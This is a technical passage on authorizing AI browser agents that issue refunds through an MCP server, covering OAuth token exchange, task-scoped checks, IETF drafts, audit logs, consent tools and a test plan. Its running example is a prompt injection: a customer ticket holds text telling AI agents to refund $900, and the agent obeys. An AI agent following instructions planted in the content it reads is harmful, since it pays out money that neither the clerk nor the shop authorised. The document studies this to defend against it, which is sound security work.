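In this invented example, Nina, a support clerk, may refund up to $50 at a time. The MCP server's account may refund up to $5,000, because supervisors use the same server. A customer writes that a lamp in order 4417 arrived broken. Nina looks at the photo and tells her browser agent to refund $35, the price of the lamp, and answer the ticket. Further down, the ticket contains text telling AI agents to refund $900. The agent follows it and calls `issueRefund` with order 4417 and an amount of $900.

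**With a shared service credential**, the shop pays the refund even though neither the customer nor Nina had a right to it. The relay confirms that Nina is signed in and forwards the call. The MCP server then contacts the payments service under its own account, which is allowed to refund up to $5,000.

A quick repair is to have the relay add Nina's employee number to the message, so that the MCP server can look up her limit. The relay has to take the number from her session, because the agent writes the tool's arguments and could supply a supervisor's number instead. The MCP server also has to verify that the relay sent the message. Otherwise, any program that can reach the server could impersonate any employee.

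**With a delegated token**, the request includes signed evidence of who Nina is and what she may refund. The payments service refuses to pay $900 because her limit is $50. But if the ticket contains a request for $50 on order 4471, which belongs to a friend of the customer, the shop pays, because Nina may refund $50 on any order. The ticket could also contain requests for eighteen $50 refunds, totaling $900, and the limit wouldn't stop any of them unless the payments service also tracked the total.

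**With a task check**, the shop also records what Nina wants, one refund of at most $35 on order 4417, before the agent opens the ticket. The payments service compares each request with that record and refuses both the $900 and $50 refunds. The record is an authority envelope with a maximum amount and a limit on how often the agent can use it.

| Request | Shared service credential | Delegated token | Delegated token and task check |
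|---|---|---|---|
| $35 on order 4417, as Nina asked | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| $900 on order 4417 | Pays | Refuses | Refuses |
| $50 on order 4471 | Pays | Pays | Refuses |

The delegated token addresses the bridge's excess privileges, and the task check guards against the bridge being misdirected. Neither protects against a customer who lied about the lamp.

As with any envelope, the agent must not be able to write the task record. The shop can ensure this if it runs its own agent. If Nina uses an agent from her browser's maker, the shop never receives her instruction. She would then have to enter the order and amount herself, somewhere the agent can't operate, such as an app on her phone. That makes the agent much less useful for a single small refund.

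### Token exchange

Nina's delegated token can come from OAuth token exchange. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines a request in which a program gives an authorization server one token and receives another that suits the next service. The program sends a subject token, which identifies the person the request is for (the subject), and can add an actor token, which identifies the program acting for that person (the actor). It can also specify the new token's scope and audience.

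If the program sends only a subject token, the new token can identify Nina but not the program acting for her. The standard calls this impersonation, because the payments service can't distinguish the program from Nina. If the program also sends an actor token, the new token can identify both, which is called delegation. The authorization server decides whether to include both identities, so the shop has to configure it to do so.

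The refund request needs two exchanges:

1. When Nina signs in, the authorization server issues a token for her to the support site.
2. When a page tool calls the relay, the relay exchanges that token for one with the MCP server as its audience. The new token names Nina as the subject and the relay as the actor.
3. The MCP server exchanges the relay's token for one with the payments service as its audience.
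4. The payments service checks the signature, audience, expiry time, scope and amount before it pays.

The last token could contain the following data, with notes added on the right:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",     // who issued the token
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",  // the service it is for
  "sub": "clerk-27",                       // Nina
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-mcp-server",            // the current actor
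    "act": { "sub": "page-tool-relay" }    // an earlier actor
  },
  "scope": "refund:create",                // the one permitted action
  "refund_limit": 50,                      // dollars per refund
  "iat": 1796472000,                       // time of issue
  "exp": 1796472060                        // expires 60 seconds later
}
```

The shop invented `refund_limit` because the standard defines fields for actors and scopes but not for amounts. The relay is the earliest actor because the browser agent has no credential of its own at the shop. The token therefore shows that the request came through a page tool, but not which agent made it.

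Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor; earlier actors are listed only for information. So if the shop wants a lower refund limit for agents than for people, the payments service can't apply it just because `page-tool-relay` appears in the token. The authorization server has to lower `refund_limit` when the relay makes its exchange.

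Exchanging a token doesn't cancel it, and the new token may remain valid even if the original is later canceled. Giving the new token a short lifetime limits the damage, and the standard's example of a call to a backend service uses a token that lasts 60 seconds. The authorization server should also authenticate each program before an exchange, since otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others. The optional `may_act` field lets Nina's original token name the relay as the program that can act for her.

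All this takes more work than token passthrough, but each service receives a token meant for it.

### Calculating the effective rights

A request should succeed only if the user, the agent and the task all permit it. If *U*, *A* and *T* are the sets of actions that each permits, the effective rights are their intersection:

*R* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Suppose the shop lets agents refund up to $200 through page tools, but doesn't let them change delivery addresses.

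| | Refunds | Orders it can view | Address changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina (*U*) | Up to $50, any order | Any | Yes |
| Agent (*A*) | Up to $200, any order | Any | No |
| Task (*T*) | One, up to $35, order 4417 | 4417 | No |
| All three (*R*) | One, up to $35, order 4417 | 4417 | No |

The refund limit is $35, the smallest of $50, $200 and $35. A refund of $900 is outside all three sets. A refund of $50 on order 4471 is in *U* and *A* but not in *T*, which is why the delegated token alone let it through.

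The formula omits the MCP server's $5,000 limit because that limit only caps what the server can carry out and should never give anyone authority. The agent's limit matters when the user has more authority than Nina. If a supervisor with a $1,000 limit told an agent to refund $600, the payments service would refuse, and the supervisor would have to issue the refund without the agent.

The task has to cover every argument that could cause harm. If `issueRefund` let the caller choose a bank card, text in the ticket could redirect Nina's $35 to a stranger, even if the order and amount were correct. The simplest solution is to remove that argument and always refund the card that paid for the order.

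Programs may also describe the same right in different terms. For example, the MCP server's tool issues refunds, while the payments service might work with payouts. Gallo treats the conversion between such terms as a policy that people must write, and points out that safety depends on writing it correctly. If the shop's conversion turned permission for one refund into permission for any payout, the intersection would be correct but the customer could still get the money.

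### IETF work on agents that act for users

A company can use token exchange now if it controls all the services involved, as the shop does. The standard gives less help when an agent's requests pass through several companies. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) points out that a token can list earlier actors, but there are no common rules for preserving and checking the list over several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a similar inconsistency between kinds of token. Both documents are individual proposals to the IETF, not standards.

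On June 1, 2026, George Fletcher told the IETF's OAuth working group that a search had found 32 drafts about agents and delegation from the previous six months, seven of them on how delegation should work. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), Fletcher wanted something more capable than the `sub` and `act.sub` fields to represent agents. Bjorn Hjelm objected that people were proposing solutions before they had agreed on the problem.

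Three days later, the IETF approved a new charter for the group (IETF, *Web Authorization Protocol*, 2026). The group's work program, as announced by the IETF, includes "Complex Delegation", which covers authorization for agents that work for users, including across several organizations.

Another group, on workload identity (WIMSE), is developing *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which describes how to apply existing standards to agents and where those standards fall short, without proposing a new protocol. IETF minutes from July show that several participants supported the draft, while one objected that it conflated definitions. By September 9 the group had adopted it and replaced it with a renamed version. Adoption means the group will work on the draft, which may still change a great deal.

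At the same meeting, Karthik Rampalli presented a proposal about agents that start helper agents. The helpers use the main agent's credentials, so every request seems to come from the main agent. The shop's payments service has the same problem when all requests come from the MCP server's account. Another participant suggested that existing OAuth features could prevent the agents from sharing credentials.

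Two other drafts concern how an agent gets its first token. Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) proposed in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* that the authorization request identify the agent as well as the application, but their draft expired in February 2026. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) uses token exchange to reach an outside company's service through the identity provider an employer already uses for sign-in. This draft is an official work item of the OAuth group and would be relevant to the shop if an outside company ran the shop's payments service.

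### Checks, logs, revocation and confirmation

The payments service is the best place for the final check, because every refund has to pass through it. A program can avoid a check in the page by calling the relay directly, or avoid a check in the relay by calling the MCP server. If an outside provider runs the payments service and can't read the shop's tokens, the MCP server has to check the limits. It should then be the only program with the payments credential and should refuse any call without a valid user token.

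The support page also has an ordinary Refund button, and a browser agent may be able to press it. The request would then look like Nina's own, so the payments service would apply only her $50 limit. The shop can prevent this by requiring a step the agent can't complete, such as touching a security key, or by keeping agents from clicking anything on that page.

The shop should log Nina's instruction and the agent's request separately. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, observe that existing logs often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated the work or what the user intended. A shared task number can connect the two entries:

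```
12:00:04  user   clerk-27         task 881  authorized one refund, order 4417, up to $35
12:00:19  agent  page-tool-relay  task 881  requested $900, order 4417: refused
```

A manager who later asks about the $900 can see from the log that Nina didn't request it. The shop can also learn from the refused request that a ticket may contain instructions for agents.

The shop must be able to revoke Nina's access, revoke the relay's access and cancel a single task. If the authorization server checks the accounts of both Nina and the relay at every exchange, disabling either account stops new tokens immediately, and existing ones expire within a minute. Canceling a task can take effect at once, because the payments service reads the task record before it pays. The shop also has to decide what happens to work already in progress, which Gallo leaves to the system's builder. For refunds, a sensible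 rule is to stop any payment that hasn't gone out and handle completed ones as ordinary disputes.

If Nina had to confirm every call, she would probably stop reading the prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 16 people in which 13 had used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts and only 3 read prompts carefully. The sample is small, but the result suggests asking for confirmation only when the user hasn't already made the decision.

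Nina doesn't need to confirm that the agent can view order 4417 or refund the $35 she specified. If she had said only "sort out this ticket", the task would have no refund amount. The agent could propose one, and the payments service could prompt Nina to approve it, showing her the order and amount from its own records. Her approval would add the refund to the task but not raise her $50 limit. The service should decide when to prompt her without relying on the page tool's `consequentialHint`.

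### Costs and alternatives

The full design adds two exchanges to each refund. The shop also has to maintain the task records and change the payments service to check them. If the authorization server goes down, the agent can't issue refunds.

A small shop can start by lowering the MCP server's limit from $5,000 to $50 and giving supervisors a separate server. This stops the $900 refund without any new token code, though the agent could still refund $50 on the wrong order. The shop could also replace `issueRefund` with a tool that only prepares a refund for Nina to send, as long as the agent can't press the final button. But for a tool that moves money, the task check is worth the extra work, because none of these simpler measures ties a payment to what the clerk asked for.

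#### Consent by parameter range

Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a program that checks calls between an AI application and its MCP servers. It classifies each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive and what the tool does with it. A user's approval can cover a range of calls, such as searches in one folder. ConLeash lets later calls within that range run without a prompt, and prompts the user again for any call outside it. Users can also write prohibitions that no approval overrides.

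The researchers tested ConLeash on recordings of 50 real sessions by six developers, with 1,435 tool calls. It detected 278 of the 291 calls (95.5 percent) that went beyond what the user had approved. An "Always Allow" setting for each tool detected none, because it never asks again. The researchers used ConLeash's own definition of a range to decide which calls went too far, so the result shows that the program applies its definition reliably, but not that the definition matches what users want.

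In a test with the same 16 people, ConLeash also reduced prompts by allowing 41.9 percent of calls under an earlier approval, and 15 of the 16 preferred it to ordinary permission prompts. Its main drawback is delay, because a language model took 4.69 seconds to classify each call. Checking the call against the user's rules took only about 8 milliseconds. If the model classifies a call wrongly, ConLeash may prompt the user unnecessarily or fail to catch a call that exceeds what the user approved.

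Ranges would suit a clerk who handles many similar tickets. Nina could approve refunds of up to $35 on orders from the customer who wrote the ticket. ConLeash's rule language can't yet express many field-specific conditions, so the shop would probably have to extend it to cover refund amounts. A range that is too wide brings back the original problem, since approval for "$50 on any order" would allow the refund on order 4471. ConLeash runs on the user's side and doesn't check calls from other programs to the MCP server, so the shop would still need its checks at the payments service.

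#### Proof of continuity

Gallo would make the history of a request part of the authorization decision. Each step has to prove that it continues the step before it, and Gallo calls the proof of one such link a proof of relationship. A proof of continuity is an unbroken chain of these links in which no step adds rights. If *C*ᵢ is the set of rights at step *i*, every step must satisfy:

*C*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *C*ᵢ

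The last step can use a right only if every earlier set included it. In the refund example, the chain would start with the one refund Nina chose. The MCP server could drop that right or pass it on, but it couldn't add anything from its $5,000 account, because that authority doesn't come from Nina's request. If the chain started with all of Nina's rights, however, the $50 refund on order 4471 would still be valid, so the proposal doesn't remove the need to define the task.

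Gallo also proves that a system can't ignore a request's history when making decisions, give programs authority of their own, and be safe from confused deputies all at once. The shop's MCP server needs its own account to serve supervisors, so the payments service has to consider where each request came from. Token exchange provides some of that history, but a service that follows the standard can't base its decision on the earlier actors. With proof of continuity, a broken link in that history would make the request invalid.

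The proposal is not ready for a shop to install, because Gallo leaves the construction of the proofs to separate work. The model also covers only a single line of steps. A large refund that needed approval from both a clerk and a supervisor would join two lines, and Gallo describes support for this as a future extension. For now, the proposal is most useful for checking a design. A reviewer can ask at each step whether any program has added a right that the original request lacked.

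### Tests for a finished bridge

A reviewer can test the bridge with invented customers and a payments service that moves no real money. The reviewer should send most requests directly to the relay with a script, because if a test relied on an agent following instructions in a ticket and the model refused, the checks behind the model would go untested. The reviewer should judge the result by the payments service's records, not the agent's report.

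The $900 request alone is a poor test of the intersection rule because it exceeds the limits of Nina, the agent and the task. The payments service might refuse it even if two of the three checks were missing. The tests below include requests that exceed only one limit. Each test starts with a new task, and the supervisor's own limit is $1,000.

| Test | Expected result | What a failure would show |
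|---|---|---|
| Nina's task allows $35 on order 4417; request $35 | One payment; the log names Nina, the relay and the task | The bridge blocks legitimate work or loses an identity |
| Send the same request again | No second payment | The agent can reuse a task |
| Nina's task allows $35 on order 4417; request $50 on order 4471 | Refused | The service doesn't check the order |
| Nina's task allows $80 by mistake; request $80 | Refused | The service doesn't check the user's limit |
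| The supervisor's task allows $600; request $600 | Refused | The service doesn't check the agent's limit |
| The supervisor's task allows $35; request $100 | Refused | The service doesn't check the task's limit |
| After Nina's refund, a clerk with a $20 limit requests $35 under a $35 task | Refused | The server reuses Nina's authorization |
| Call the MCP server without a user's token | Refused | The server falls back on its own account |
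| Use a token issued for another service | Refused | The service doesn't check the audience |
| Use a token two minutes after its issue | Refused | The service doesn't check the expiry time |
| Disable Nina's account, then call a page tool | No new token; old tokens stop within 60 seconds | Revocation doesn't reach the authorization server |
| Cancel the task just before payment | Refused | The service uses an old copy of the task |
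| Nina presses the Refund button for $50 and touches her security key | Paid; the log shows no agent | The task check also blocks people |

The shop should repeat these tests whenever someone changes the MCP server's account or adds a tool, even if the relay's code stays the same. A new power can make old code unsafe, as it did with Hardy's compiler.
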